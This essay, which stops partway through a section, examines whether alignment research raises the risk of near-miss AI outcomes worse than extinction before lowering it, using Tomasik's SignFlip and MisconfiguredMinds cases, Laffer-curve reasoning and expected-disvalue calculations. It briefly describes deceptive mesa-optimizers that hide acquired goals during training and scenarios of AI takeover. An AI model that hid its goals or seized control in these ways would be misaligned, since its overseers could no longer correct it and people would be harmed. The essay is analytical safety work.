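# How progress in AI alignment changes the odds of extinction, near-miss suffering and good outcomes

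## Three kinds of outcome and the question about them

AI alignment is research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Much of it concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a human's, and superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. If such a system gained control over the future, its goals would largely determine what the future contained. Discussion usually considers two possibilities, that alignment succeeds and the future goes well, or that it fails and humanity dies out. A smaller group of writers argues for a third, that an alignment effort that almost succeeds could produce a future with more suffering than one in which everybody had died. If so, research that brings AI closer to human values might raise the risk of the worst outcomes before lowering it.

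The argument involves three kinds of outcome. In a good outcome, the AI's values match the intended ones well enough for the future to go well. In a wide miss, the AI's values have almost nothing to do with human ones. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that aims only to make as many paperclips as possible and uses the Earth and its inhabitants as raw material. In simple models, a wide miss therefore means extinction. In a near miss, the AI's values are close to the intended ones but contain an error that makes the result bad.

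In an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik uses "near miss" in the dictionary sense of something that falls just short of success. Safety engineers use the term for an accident that nearly happened and hurt nobody, whereas in alignment a near miss is an accident that does happen. It also presupposes an attempt to give an AI human values. These occupy a very small part of the space of possible values, so an AI whose makers never aimed at them would be unlikely to end up close to them.

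### Outcomes worse than extinction

Many people think some fates are worse than death for a single person. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) apply this idea to civilisations. They cite a survey of hospital patients with severe illnesses, most of whom rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed as worse than dying. The patients were judging these states in advance, and people may feel differently once they are in them. People who choose euthanasia where it is legal are better evidence, because they are judging the life they have. Similarly, a civilisation could survive in conditions that most of its members would find worse than never having lived.

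Sotala and Gloor define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of an outcome with severe suffering in astronomical amounts, far more than the Earth has ever seen. They cite published estimates that a single star could support up to 10²⁵ minds and that colonisation could eventually reach tens of millions of galaxies. If even a small fraction of those minds led hellish lives, their suffering would far exceed all the suffering in human and animal history.

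An s-risk need not involve extinction, or even a future that is bad on balance. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) describes a future with 10²⁵ unhappy beings and 10³⁵ happy ones. The event that creates the unhappy beings still counts as an s-risk, even though the happy ones outnumber them by ten billion to one. Near misses are only one route to s-risks. Sotala and Gloor also discuss economic competition that favors miserable workers, and technology that gives sadists more scope to cause suffering.

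Comparing outcomes requires a number for how bad each one is, called its disvalue. Here, a good outcome has a disvalue of 0 and extinction has a disvalue of 1. A near miss with a disvalue of 5 would be five times as bad as extinction, relative to a good outcome. These numbers can't be measured, because they depend on what a person values.

To a classical utilitarian, who adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, a vast happy future is as good, compared with an empty universe, as an equally vast miserable one is bad. If losing the happy future to extinction has a disvalue of 1, a near miss that is as miserable as the good outcome is happy has a disvalue of 2. For someone who gives suffering ten times as much weight, the same near miss has a disvalue of 11. These figures are illustrations, not estimates. The Center on Long-Term Risk uses the term "normative exchange rate" for the underlying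 judgement of how much happiness, if any, can make up for a given amount of suffering.

Some moral views are hard to place on this scale. Sotala and Gloor describe the intuition that it matters to make existing people happy but not to create new happy people. Someone who holds it can still object to extinction because of the deaths, but won't see the absence of trillions of future lives as much of a loss. This shrinks the gap in value between a good outcome and extinction, so a near miss becomes enormously bad relative to that gap. Others hold that no amount of happiness can offset torture. On that view, no finite number can express how bad a future containing torture would be.

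### SignFlip and MisconfiguredMinds

Tomasik gives two examples of how a near miss might be worse than extinction. The first, SignFlip, he presents as a toy case and hopefully an unrealistic one. An AGI contains a perfect representation of human values as a utility function, a rule that scores every possible state of the world, and its designers instruct it to maximise the score. Then an error, such as a cosmic ray striking the hardware, reverses the sign, and the AGI steers towards the states with the lowest score. It now uses its description of what humans care about to determine what to destroy and what to inflict. It spreads through every galaxy within its reach and fills them with torment. A paperclip maximiser would not aim to cause torment, because its goal does not refer to human misery.

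In SignFlip, a more accurate specification gives a worse result. Tomasik gives the example of campaigners who persuade humanity that insects matter. If the AGI's designers accurately include this concern, the reversed AGI has a reason to create tormented ants and cockroaches in astronomical numbers, whereas without the campaign it would have ignored them.

The cosmic ray comes from Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, which Sotala and Gloor credit to the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the entry, a "hyperexistential risk" means an AGI whose outcome is worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. According to the entry, an AGI that maximises the true human value function is very close in design to one that minimises it, because a tiny change turns the one into the other.

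Error-correcting memory would deal with sign flips caused by cosmic rays. Tomasik finds human sign errors slightly more worrying, having dropped minus signs himself in college physics, but sanity checks and independent teams would catch many of those too. He gives one real example of a reversed instruction. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, an aide to John Podesta, Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, asked the campaign's IT staff whether an email warning of a break-in to Podesta's account was real. Charles Delavan replied that the email was "legitimate" and that Podesta should change his password. Delavan says he meant to type "illegitimate". The attackers got into the account, which either a correct reply or a meaningless one would have prevented.

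In the second example, MisconfiguredMinds, humans ask an AGI to fill the reachable universe with as many happy creatures as possible. The AGI pursues that goal, not its opposite, but its notion of a happy mind is slightly wrong. It builds as many brains as the available matter and energy allow, and these brains are a little abnormal and suffer from depression, anxiety, schizophrenia or some unnamed illness. Tomasik thinks this example is perhaps slightly more realistic than SignFlip, but still too simple.

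Suffering would be vastly denser in SignFlip, where the AGI optimises for it directly, than in MisconfiguredMinds, where it is a defect in something meant to be good. The total amount of suffering also depends on which minds one counts, and for how much. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion. If the computing power needed to simulate a brain is proportional to its number of neurons (a crude assumption, as Tomasik says), simulating one human takes as much as simulating about 28 cows. Anyone who values a cow at more than a twenty-eighth of a human would then find a universe of wretched cows worse than a universe of wretched people.

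The goals that are safest to give an AI differ between the examples. Negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, would never ask for a universe full of happy minds, so they would avoid MisconfiguredMinds. That caution doesn't help in SignFlip, because negative and classical utilitarians agree that the worst state is maximal suffering.

Something similar happens without AI. Tomasik cites mercy release, a practice in which Buddhists free animals that would otherwise die. It has become a trade in which hunters trap birds and other animals so that believers can buy and release them. The animals are kept in appalling conditions, and hunters often catch them again after their release. This is a near miss because none of these animals would be in a cage if nobody had cared about freeing animals. Tomasik presumes that human concern for animals still prevents more suffering than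 it causes, which is a reason not to read too much into the case.

### How far the builders were in control

*Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016) sorts the AI futures that might contain great suffering by how much control the builders had over the AI's goals. At one end is "controlled AI gone bad", where the builders give the AI exactly the goals they wanted, but those goals are bad. Religious fundamentalists, for example, might build an AI to punish sinners. A more well-meaning team might forget about nonhuman minds, or let every living person rule a galaxy without restrictions, even though some of them are psychopaths.

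This class fits awkwardly into a scheme of good outcomes, near misses and extinctions, because alignment has succeeded in the technical sense. A model that counts every success as a good outcome leaves it out. More recent work gives it more attention. According to its summary, *The moral blind spot in AI governance* divides the risks into human misuse of AI, uncontrolled misaligned AI, and uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values, and emphasizes the last.

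Gloor's middle category is the near miss, or "nearly-controlled AI", in which the builders knew the risks and tried to get things right but made a mistake. One of his two cases, "miserable creatures", is essentially MisconfiguredMinds. The AI's goal specifies human-like beings and conditions meant to be good for them, but the conditions turn out to be bad. In the other case, the AI cares about sentient minds in the proper way but acts in unfortunate ways because it has poor starting beliefs, a mistaken picture of what exists, or a faulty decision theory. This is strictly an error of judgement, not of values, so Gloor's category is somewhat broader than a definition of near misses based on values alone.

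Sotala and Gloor describe another way the values themselves could go wrong. An AI might learn human values from the record of what people have defended. In Victorian London, for example, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "lascivious" dreams, which they thought worse than the pain. An AI that gave such values too much weight, or adopted the human desire to punish, would have a recognisably human outlook but could still cause or allow immense suffering.

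At the far end is uncontrolled AI, with goals its creators never intended. This is the wide miss, and it may not be free of suffering either. Gloor lists three ways in which such an AI could cause suffering as a by-product:

- It might run on huge numbers of subordinate programs or robots that are capable of suffering, if these work well for its purposes.
- It might simulate the evolution of life in order to learn about aliens or about human psychology, in enough detail for the simulated animals to feel pain.
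- It might fight other AIs for resources.

In each of these cases, suffering is a by-product of the means used to pursue another goal. Gloor suspects that an AI with an easily satisfied goal, such as guarding one paperclip, would cause more of this suffering than a paperclip maximiser. The maximiser would use most of its resources to make paperclips and have little left for simulations, while the guardian would have almost no other use for its resources.

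Scoring a wide miss simply as extinction therefore leaves out the suffering it may involve. If wide misses involve a lot of suffering, the difference between them and near misses is smaller than it looks. Tomasik doubts that near misses are worse in total, because the AGI in MisconfiguredMinds might share enough human values to avoid creating the most extreme agony, while a paperclip maximiser would have no such inhibition. He adds that SignFlip and more realistic scenarios like it could be so devastating that they outweigh this even at a very low probability, and says he has no firm opinion.

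### Where the idea came from

Tomasik's essay refers readers to David Althaus's 2014 explanation of near misses, but the idea is older. *The AI design space near the FAI [draft]*, which was on the discussion forum LessWrong by May 2012, already claims that an AI close to "friendly" (the term then current for aligned) can be more dangerous than one built with no attempt at friendliness. One of its examples is an AI that loves mankind and concludes that it should put mankind down, like an old, sick dog.

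In the comments, a reader tightened the argument by pointing out that AI designs can become much worse than a random AI as they approach friendliness. The reader added that human error makes it almost certain that the result will be either a bad random AI or a monstrous almost-friendly one, so it is not obvious that pushing towards friendly AI helps. Another commenter objected that people are not intelligent or reliable enough to get that close, and are far more likely to build an AI that kills everyone. Much of the later disagreement is already present in this exchange, where the first commenter is mainly concerned with how bad a near miss would be and the second with how likely it is.

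The idea came up again the next year in Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that was then working on friendly AI. One participant wanted to know how "worse-than-paperclipping AIs" are distributed around friendly ones, and how much extra effort it would take to get past them. The participant expected to learn this only by trying to build the systems, not by theorizing.

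In a 2016 paper, Gloor turned the worry into a research proposal, crediting the central idea to Tomasik. Gloor's institute had at first focused on whether AI safety as a whole is good or bad for reducing suffering, but he came to think it more important to find the parts of AI safety that help most. A year later, Sotala and Gloor discussed near misses as a form of "flawed realization", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They warned that small changes to a recipe for utopia might produce far more suffering than a superintelligence with completely alien goals. They also recommended general alignment research, arguing that most humans oppose such outcomes and that an AI aligned with humans would prevent them. In an essay that mentions events of 2018, Tomasik describes a risk of near misses that rises and then falls as research advances.

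### Two questions to keep apart

A paper can warn about small errors and recommend alignment research without contradicting itself, because two different questions are involved. One is whether the research makes the worst outcomes more likely. The other is whether it raises expected disvalue, which is the average disvalue of all outcomes, weighted by their probability.

Alignment research can make extinction less likely while making both good outcomes and near misses more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that ten worlds are all heading for extinction, and a research programme turns nine of them into good outcomes and the tenth into a near miss. The chance of a near miss, the worst outcome, rises from zero to one in ten. Expected disvalue falls if a near miss is less than ten times as bad as extinction, and rises if it is more than ten times as bad. Someone who cares most about avoiding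 the worst case, which can be measured in several ways, might reject the programme even if it lowers expected disvalue.

If a near miss would be bad enough, even a very small probability of it can largely determine the average outcome. Tomasik supposes that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain, and that SignFlip would produce the maximum. For someone who wants only to minimise suffering, any chance of SignFlip above one in a million would then make the existence of values opposed to suffering harmful in expectation. He calls the calculation simplistic and does not claim to know whether concern for suffering is harmful on balance.

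## Why near-miss risk rises before it falls

In his Reducing Suffering essay, Brian Tomasik argues that near-miss risk would first rise and then fall as humanity did more alignment research. If nobody did any, the result would be something like a paperclip maximiser, and near-miss risk would be basically zero because nobody had pointed the AI towards human values. Perfect alignment research would produce an AI that fully shared human values, so there would be no near miss either. Between these extremes there is some risk, so it must peak somewhere. Whether a little more research raises or lowers near-miss risk depends on which side of the peak humanity is on.

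Tomasik compares this to the Laffer curve, which relates the rate of a tax to the revenue it raises. A tax of 0% raises nothing, and an income tax of 100% also raises nothing if people stop earning because the state would take all of it. Revenue is therefore highest at some rate in between. The curve is named after the economist Arthur Laffer, who made it famous in the 1970s, but Alan Blinder's *Thoughts on the Laffer Curve* quotes a complete description of it from 1844.

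One of Tomasik's examples from ordinary life has the same pattern. Anthony, an animal advocate, spreads compassion for animals, hoping that people will protect them and the environment. He persuades Briana to care about animals, but she decides that nature is full of misery and campaigns to reduce wild habitats, which horrifies Anthony. She becomes his opponent because she adopts only some of his values. She might have spent her time collecting stamps if he had never influenced her, and she would have defended the habitats if she had adopted all of his values.

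### What the argument assumes

Let r stand for the progress of research, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), and pN(r) for the probability of a near miss at that level. The argument has five premises:

- With no research, a near miss has no chance of happening: pN(0) = 0.
- With perfect research, it again has no chance: pN(1) = 0.
- At some level in between, pN is above zero.
- pN changes continuously with r, without jumps.
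- A single number, r, is enough to describe the state of research.

A continuous function on an interval that includes its endpoints always reaches a maximum. Since the near-miss risk pN is zero at both ends and positive somewhere between them, its maximum must lie between them. This is also true if the risk at the ends is above zero, as long as some intermediate level of research carries more risk than either extreme.

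Blinder derives the tax version from Rolle's theorem, a result from first-year calculus. If a smooth function is zero at two points, it must be flat somewhere between them. The flat spot could be the bottom of a dip rather than a peak, so he adds the condition that revenue rises as the tax rate increases from zero. He concludes that the Laffer curve's existence is a result of mathematics, not economics. The near-miss version likewise requires very little knowledge of AI, which makes it hard to dispute for anyone who accepts the premises but also limits what anyone can learn from it.

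This argument assumes that near-miss risk changes continuously as alignment improves. If any imperfection in an AI's values, however small, made a near miss more likely than a good outcome, near-miss risk might keep rising until alignment was perfect and only then drop to zero. No achievable amount of research would get past the peak. Such a jump seems unlikely, because nobody knows exactly how accurate an AI's values have to be. Even if a sharp threshold separates near misses from good outcomes, uncertainty about where it lies spreads the change in probability over a range. But that range could be narrow and very close to perfection, which would leave much the same practical problem.

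### What the endpoints leave open

The premises imply that near-miss risk has at least one peak, but they don't determine its height or position. For example, the curves r(1 − r)⁹ and r⁹(1 − r) are both zero at both ends. The first peaks when research is a tenth of the way to perfection, so most of the research would reduce near-miss risk. The second peaks nine-tenths of the way there, so most of the research would increase it. Both peaks are at about 4%, and multiplying either curve by a constant changes its height without moving the peak.

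Near-miss risk may also have more than one peak. Adding the two curves together gives a peak near each end and a deep dip in the middle. Something like this could happen if different near misses became likely at different stages. The defective minds in MisconfiguredMinds require only a rough idea of happiness, whereas the reversed goal in SignFlip is worst when the AI has an accurate description of human values. If the first danger came early and the second came late, near-miss risk could fall for a long time and then rise again.

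The mathematician Martin Gardner made fun of the Laffer curve for leaving so much unspecified. The blog Healthcare Economist describes his "neo-Laffer curve", which matches the original near 0% and 100% but loses that shape in between.

The peak of a tax curve can't be found from its endpoints alone. In Blinder's simplest example, a flat tax on wages, the peak depends on how strongly workers and employers respond to a change in pay. If a 1% change in the wage changes both the supply of labour and the demand for it by 2%, revenue rises until the tax rate reaches two-thirds. If both change by 5%, revenue peaks at a rate of one-third.

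Blinder also examines a model with taxes on both labour and capital. The results depend heavily on how readily people move their work and capital from home to the market when both wages and returns rise. If they don't respond at all, revenue from the capital tax keeps rising until the rate reaches 100%. If a 1% rise in wages and returns brings 2% more labour and capital to the market, revenue from the capital tax peaks at a rate between 42% and 57%. Blinder took the actual US rate on capital to be about 40%, which could be close to the peak or far below it, depending on the size of the response. He thought a response as large as 2% very implausible, but economists knew little about it. He wrote that there is "a long way" between proving that the curve exists and showing that existing taxes are on its downhill side.

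Decades of tax data have not settled which tax rate raises the most revenue. *How High Might the Revenue-maximizing Tax Rate Be?* (Usher, 2014) lists published estimates that range from 25% to 100%, although they rest on different assumptions and aren't strictly comparable. It also shows two different curves that pass through the same point with the same slope. By analogy, even someone who knew today's near-miss risk and knew it was rising couldn't tell from this how far away its peak was. Alignment researchers are in a worse position than economists, because governments can count their tax receipts, while nobody has seen an AGI take control of the future.

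### Would anybody build an AI with random goals?

A tax rate of 0% certainly raises no revenue, but the effect of a 100% rate is disputed. Usher points out that a common method of estimating the peak assumes that revenue falls to zero at 100%, when it might keep rising. Perfect alignment rules out near misses by definition, so it is more doubtful whether their risk is also zero with no alignment research.

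On the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, MichaelStJules (2021) asked *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?* In one answer, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who declared a conflict of interest, distinguished three kinds of AI: one that tries to do what a human wants, one that tries to do something "kinda weirdly and vaguely related" to it, and one that tries to do something totally random. He didn't think random goals were likely even if no safety community existed, because everybody who builds an AI wants it to do what they want, and the obvious techniques people would try first would be good enough to rule out random goals, though not good enough to get the goals right.

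Byrnes compared the problem to throwing darts. The bullseye is worth a lot of points, some other parts of the board have very negative scores, and a dart that misses the board scores zero. If players usually miss the board, slightly better aim could lower their score. Byrnes expected that hitting the board would be easy, and that better aim would therefore bring the dart closer to the bullseye.

If he is right, near-miss risk may fall from the start instead of rising first. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the risk is 60% with only developers' ordinary efforts, and that each advance in alignment research lowers it. The risk is then highest before any of those advances.

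MichaelStJules objected that Byrnes's vaguely related goals cover everything between random goals and the right ones, and that an AI anywhere in this range could have more or fewer human values. If safety work raises the risk of suffering near the random end, some further argument is needed to show that it wouldn't also do so near the other end. For example, an AI that cares more about sentient beings might create far more of them. Byrnes replied that minds that suffer are a very specific arrangement of matter, so an AI with a random goal would almost certainly not produce any, except possibly its own mind. Human designers, however, are likely to give an AI a concept of suffering, which could then become part of its goals. This explains why the danger begins once an AI has some human concepts, but it doesn't show that the danger falls steadily after that. MichaelStJules still doubted that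 it would, even if every AI were sure to have goals at least vaguely related to the right ones.

Byrnes's claim also depends on how people build AGI. He made it about the design he considered most likely, and accepted that others would disagree. He made an exception for the "deceptive mesa-optimizer", a system that acquires its own goal during training and hides it. Such a system could end up with a goal as arbitrary as wanting everything in its field of view to be white, despite reasonable efforts to prevent this.

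This exception matters because customers and developers can see how a system behaves, but not what it ultimately wants. *Could AI alignment research be bad?*, a Q&A page on AI safety, says a company would be unlikely to deploy an AI that couldn't reliably do what its designers wanted. That supports Byrnes on visible behaviour. But the page adds that an incompletely or deceptively aligned system might behave well enough for a company to release it. So even if commercial pressure ensures that everyone who builds AI tries to align it, the result could still be an AI with essentially random goals.

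A world with no alignment research may therefore never exist, but this doesn't refute Tomasik's argument. His starting point could be hypothetical, with real research beginning partway along the curve. Whether it begins before or after the peak is a separate dispute.

### One scale or several

Usher also objects to the Laffer curve because revenue at a given tax rate may depend on how the government spends the money, in which case there isn't a single curve. Near-miss risk similarly depends on the kind of alignment research people do as well as the amount. Tomasik thinks that someone worried about near misses probably has better options, such as research on how to avoid them, than pushing the total amount of standard research up or down. Research on avoiding near misses could lower the whole risk curve, whereas the argument from the endpoints covers only movement along it.

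In the discussion with MichaelStJules, Byrnes made a related distinction between bringing an AI's goals as close as possible to the full range of human values and reducing the risk of catastrophic accidents. The second aim includes asking whether anybody should attempt such close alignment. If researchers concluded that the attempt is too dangerous and recommended AI with more limited goals, the field would have made progress without moving AI closer to human values. MichaelStJules replied that the two aims are hard to separate in practice, because research on teaching values to AI may contribute to a later attempt at close alignment, whatever the researchers recommend.

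Perfect alignment may also mean different things for different groups. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that alignment with many stakeholders, such as all of humanity, is difficult to define. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) defines alignment as a match between an AI's goals and those of some group, for example its designers or users. An AI that perfectly matched its designers' values would pose no near-miss risk to them, but it could still be a near miss for everyone whose values differed from theirs in some important respect.

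Different measures of alignment can also rank the same outcomes differently. *ARCHES* counts an extremely powerful AI as misaligned only if humanity couldn't survive its deployment. By that standard, an AI that kept people alive in misery would not be misaligned, but in Tomasik's argument it could be the main danger.

### What the vertical axis leaves out

Tomasik's curve shows only near-miss risk, so it leaves out the suffering that wide misses and fully aligned AI could cause. In his Reducing Suffering essay, he leaves open which of the three outcomes would be worst overall, partly because a near-miss AI might misunderstand sentience and create much less of it than an aligned AI would, and so perhaps less suffering. He finds this especially plausible if the aligned AI inherits the uglier human impulses. As an example, he notes that for thousands of years many Christians and Muslims have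 regarded eternal torture as just.

Perfect alignment rules out a near miss, but it doesn't guarantee little suffering. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns that AI aligned with society's present values could lock in its moral blind spots. *Misalignment or misuse?* discusses a trade-off in which more alignment makes an AI takeover less likely but increases the expected risk that people misuse AI, though it notes that this trade-off doesn't follow from the definition of alignment alone. If these dangers were large, total suffering could keep rising after near-miss risk had peaked. If wide misses caused a lot of suffering, the total could instead fall while near-miss risk was still rising.

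The severity of near misses may also change as research advances. Suppose, for illustration, that near misses are twice as bad as extinction when their probability peaks at 20%. If extinction has a disvalue of 1, they contribute 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 to expected disvalue. If further research halves their probability but makes the remaining ones ten times as bad as extinction, they contribute 0.1 × 10 = 1, more than double the earlier figure. This could most obviously happen with SignFlip.

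Even if every near miss were equally bad, Tomasik's curve wouldn't show whether research does harm on balance. Two research programmes could each start from certain extinction and raise the chance of a near miss from zero to 10%. The first leaves a 90% chance of extinction and no chance of a good outcome, while the second leaves a 20% chance of extinction and a 70% chance of a good outcome. Both reach the same height on the curve, but if a near miss is five times as bad as extinction, expected disvalue rises from 1 to 1.4 in the first programme and falls to 0.7 in the second.

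## Expected disvalue and the worst-case tail

Some simple accounting shows how the effect of research on expected disvalue depends on where it moves probability. Let pE, pN and pG be the probabilities of extinction, a near miss and a good outcome, which add up to 1, and let dE, dN and dG be their disvalues. Expected disvalue is then pE × dE + pN × dN + pG × dG. Suppose research moves the following amounts of probability:

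- x from extinction to near misses
- y from near misses to good outcomes
- z from extinction straight to good outcomes

Extinction loses x + z, near misses gain x − y, and good outcomes gain y + z. Multiplying each change by the matching disvalue and collecting the terms gives the change in expected disvalue:

x(dN − dE) − y(dN − dG) − z(dE − dG)

If a near miss is worse than extinction, and extinction is worse than a good outcome, then x does harm while y and z do good.

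Suppose the chances are 60% for extinction, 10% for a near miss and 30% for a good outcome. Research then moves 10 percentage points from extinction to near misses and 2 points from near misses to good outcomes, but none straight from extinction to good outcomes. The chances become 50%, 18% and 32%. On the usual scale, with extinction at 1 and a good outcome at 0, if a near miss has a disvalue of 3, expected disvalue rises from 0.90 to 1.04. The formula gives the same increase: 0.10 × 2 − 0.02 × 3 = 0.14. If a near miss has a disvalue of only 1.2, expected disvalue falls from 0.720 to 0.716, even though near misses are almost twice as likely.

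Let k be the disvalue of a near miss on this scale. Research then changes expected disvalue by k(x − y) − (x + z). If research makes near misses more likely, it raises expected disvalue only when k is greater than (x + z)/(x − y), which is the fall in the probability of extinction divided by the rise in the probability of a near miss. In the example, this ratio is 10/8, or 1.25. If research doesn't make near misses more likely, it lowers expected disvalue no matter how bad they are.

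The break-even point depends heavily on z. If the same research also moved 14 points straight from extinction to good outcomes, it would do harm only if k were above 3. The exact routes don't matter, because moving one point from extinction to near misses and another from near misses to good outcomes has the same effect as moving one point straight from extinction to good outcomes.

The formula also treats the severity of near misses as fixed. If research changes that severity, the formula needs an extra term equal to the change in dN multiplied by the new probability of a near miss. If the research in the example also raises the average disvalue of a near miss from 1.2 to 1.5, this term adds 0.18 × 0.3 = 0.054, and expected disvalue rises overall from 0.72 to 0.77.

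### Three measures of the worst case

An average can hide a growing chance of a terrible outcome, so someone who cares especially about the worst case needs another measure.

The simplest measure is the disvalue of the worst outcome that is still possible. In the example, this is 3 both before and after the research. Because the measure ignores probability, it would still be 3 if the chance of a near miss rose to 99% or fell to one in a billion. Research can lower it only by making the worst near misses impossible, which nobody can promise for an error like SignFlip. For some models, there are also proofs that catastrophic proxies (value functions that resemble the intended one without matching it) persist as alignment improves. This measure can therefore stay the same through decades of successful research.

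The tail probability is the chance of an outcome whose disvalue exceeds a threshold set higher than the disvalue of extinction. With a threshold of 2, this probability rises from 10% to 18% in the example. But the result depends on the threshold. If near misses have a disvalue of 1.2, the tail probability at that threshold is zero both before and after the research. Tail probability also ignores how far an outcome exceeds the threshold, so a near miss three times as bad as extinction counts the same as one three million times as bad.

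The tail mean, which people in finance call conditional value at risk, is the average disvalue of the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 20%. In the example, the worst 20% before the research consists of 10 percentage points of near misses and 10 of extinction, with an average disvalue of 2. After the research, it consists of 18 points of near misses and 2 of extinction, with an average of 2.8. The tail mean reflects both probability and severity, but it stops rising once near misses fill the whole share. For the worst 10%, it is 3 both before and after the research.

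The table below shows five hypothetical stages of research. Near misses have a disvalue of 3 except in the last column, and the threshold for the tail probability is 2.

| Extinction / near miss / good | Worst possible outcome | Tail probability | Mean of worst 20% | Expected disvalue | Expected disvalue if a near miss counts 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% / 1% / 4% | 3 | 1% | 1.1 | 0.98 | 0.962 |
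| 60% / 10% / 30% | 3 | 10% | 2.0 | 0.90 | 0.720 |
| 50% / 18% / 32% | 3 | 18% | 2.8 | 1.04 | 0.716 |
| 20% / 12% / 68% | 3 | 12% | 2.2 | 0.56 | 0.344 |
| 4% / 2% / 94% | 3 | 2% | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.064 |

The tail probability and the tail mean both peak at the third stage. Expected disvalue also has a local peak there if a near miss is three times as bad as extinction, but it falls from each stage to the next if a near miss is only slightly worse. The probabilities in the table are arbitrary, and deriving them would require a model of how the error in an AI's values shrinks.

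### Whether the tail deserves extra weight

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) describes a case in which the average improves while the worst outcome becomes more likely. His target is longtermism, the view that our most urgent priority is to make the far future long and good. In his model, a billion years of great happiness for ten billion people has a value of 10¹⁹, and an equally long and populous future of misery has a value of −10¹⁹. The happy future initially has a one in 100,000 chance, and the miserable one has a one in ten million chance. Extinction and a broad range of middling futures make up the remaining probability.

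A donor can give to a "Happy Future Fund", which lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 and raises the chances of all other futures in proportion. The happy future gains a hundred times as much probability as the miserable one, so expected value rises by about a billion years of extremely happy human life, even though the worst future also becomes more likely.

Pettigrew then replaces expected value with philosopher Lara Buchak's rule, which allows for risk aversion. The rule starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, multiplied by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. Using the chance itself gives ordinary expected value, while raising it to the power of 1.5 makes uncertain improvements count for less. Pettigrew's example is a birdwatcher with an even chance of seeing 100 new species or none. Since 0.5 to the power of 1.5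 is about 0.35, she values the trip as much as seeing about 35 species for certain. With an exponent above 1.5, the Happy Future Fund is worse than doing nothing, and a charity that peacefully hastens human extinction is better than either.

The same rule reverses the verdict in the earlier example with a near miss at 1.2. The research lowered expected disvalue from 0.720 to 0.716, but with an exponent of 1.5 it raises the risk-weighted figure from 0.865 to 0.870. A moderately risk-averse person would therefore reject research that a risk-neutral person would narrowly accept.

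Pettigrew argues that this could be a moral matter, and not just one of temperament. He imagines eight climbers roped together below a dangerous stretch of mountain. A fall would badly injure them all. The leader has no time to consult the others, but she knows five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because someone making a choice that could seriously harm other people should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. He doesn't think the most cautious person should always decide, since a government may build nuclear power stations even if some reasonable people consider them too dangerous.

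He remains agnostic about the conclusion and expects many readers to see it as a reason to reject the moral assumptions behind it. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, a reply to his argument, objects that even strong aversion to risk wouldn't justify hastening extinction, because it might be better to reduce the future risks directly. That option exists in the earlier example too. If the research moved 10 percentage points from near misses to good outcomes instead of 2, near-miss risk would stay at 10%. With a near miss assigned a disvalue of 3, expected disvalue would fall from 0.90 to 0.80, and a risk-averse person would have no reason to object.

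### How moral views set the weights

The value of k depends partly on a person's moral views. Let h be the happiness in a good outcome, s the suffering in a near miss, and w the weight the person gives to suffering relative to happiness. Suppose that a good outcome contains no suffering and a near miss no happiness. Compared with a good outcome, extinction loses h, while a near miss loses h and adds weighted suffering of ws, so k = 1 + ws/h. In the first example, research does harm if k is above 1.25, that is, if ws is more than a quarter of h.

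For a classical utilitarian, w is 1, so a near miss would have to contain more than a quarter as much suffering as a good outcome contains happiness. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays on improving the futures in which humanity survives, MacAskill (2025) says he weights bads such as suffering roughly 4 to 10 times as heavily as goods. With those weights, the threshold falls from a quarter to between a sixteenth and a fortieth.

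If only suffering counts, and neither extinction nor a good outcome contains any, then dE and dG are both zero. Expected disvalue is then pN × dN, which is proportional to near-miss risk. The research in the example increases expected disvalue by 80%, however bad a near miss is, and the lower risk of extinction does not offset the increase.

But a good outcome may contain some suffering. Suppose it contains a twentieth as much as a near miss, and extinction still contains none. For someone who counts only suffering, expected disvalue is more than five times as high at the last stage of the table as at the first, mostly because of suffering in good outcomes. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* makes the related argument that aligning AI with human intent seems neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent s-risks from AI.

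If wide misses also contain suffering, dE is no longer zero, and k becomes the ratio of the suffering in a near miss to that in a wide miss. If good outcomes contain no suffering, the break-even point in the first example is again 1.25.

The guide also says the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction, which limits their importance on some moral views. For example, an outcome with a 0.1% probability would have to be 600 times as bad as extinction to add as much expected disvalue as a 60% chance of extinction.

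### Models with no outcome below zero

Some models set the value of extinction at zero and measure how much better other futures are. On this scale, value is 1 minus disvalue, so a good outcome has a value of 1 and a near miss with a disvalue of 3 has a value of −2. If a model contains no negative values, no near miss can be worse than extinction, so moving probability from extinction to near misses can't do harm. Research that moves probability only in the three ways described above can then never raise expected disvalue.

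Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a model of this kind. The term "p(doom)" is shorthand for the probability that AI wipes out humanity or permanently disempowers it. They build it from four probabilities: p₁ that AI able to do all economically valuable work better than people arrives, p₂ that it takes over the main decisions, p₃ that its goals are misaligned, and p₄ that an AI with good goals at first can't correct them later. These combine as follows:

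p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four are 50%, p(doom) is about 19%.

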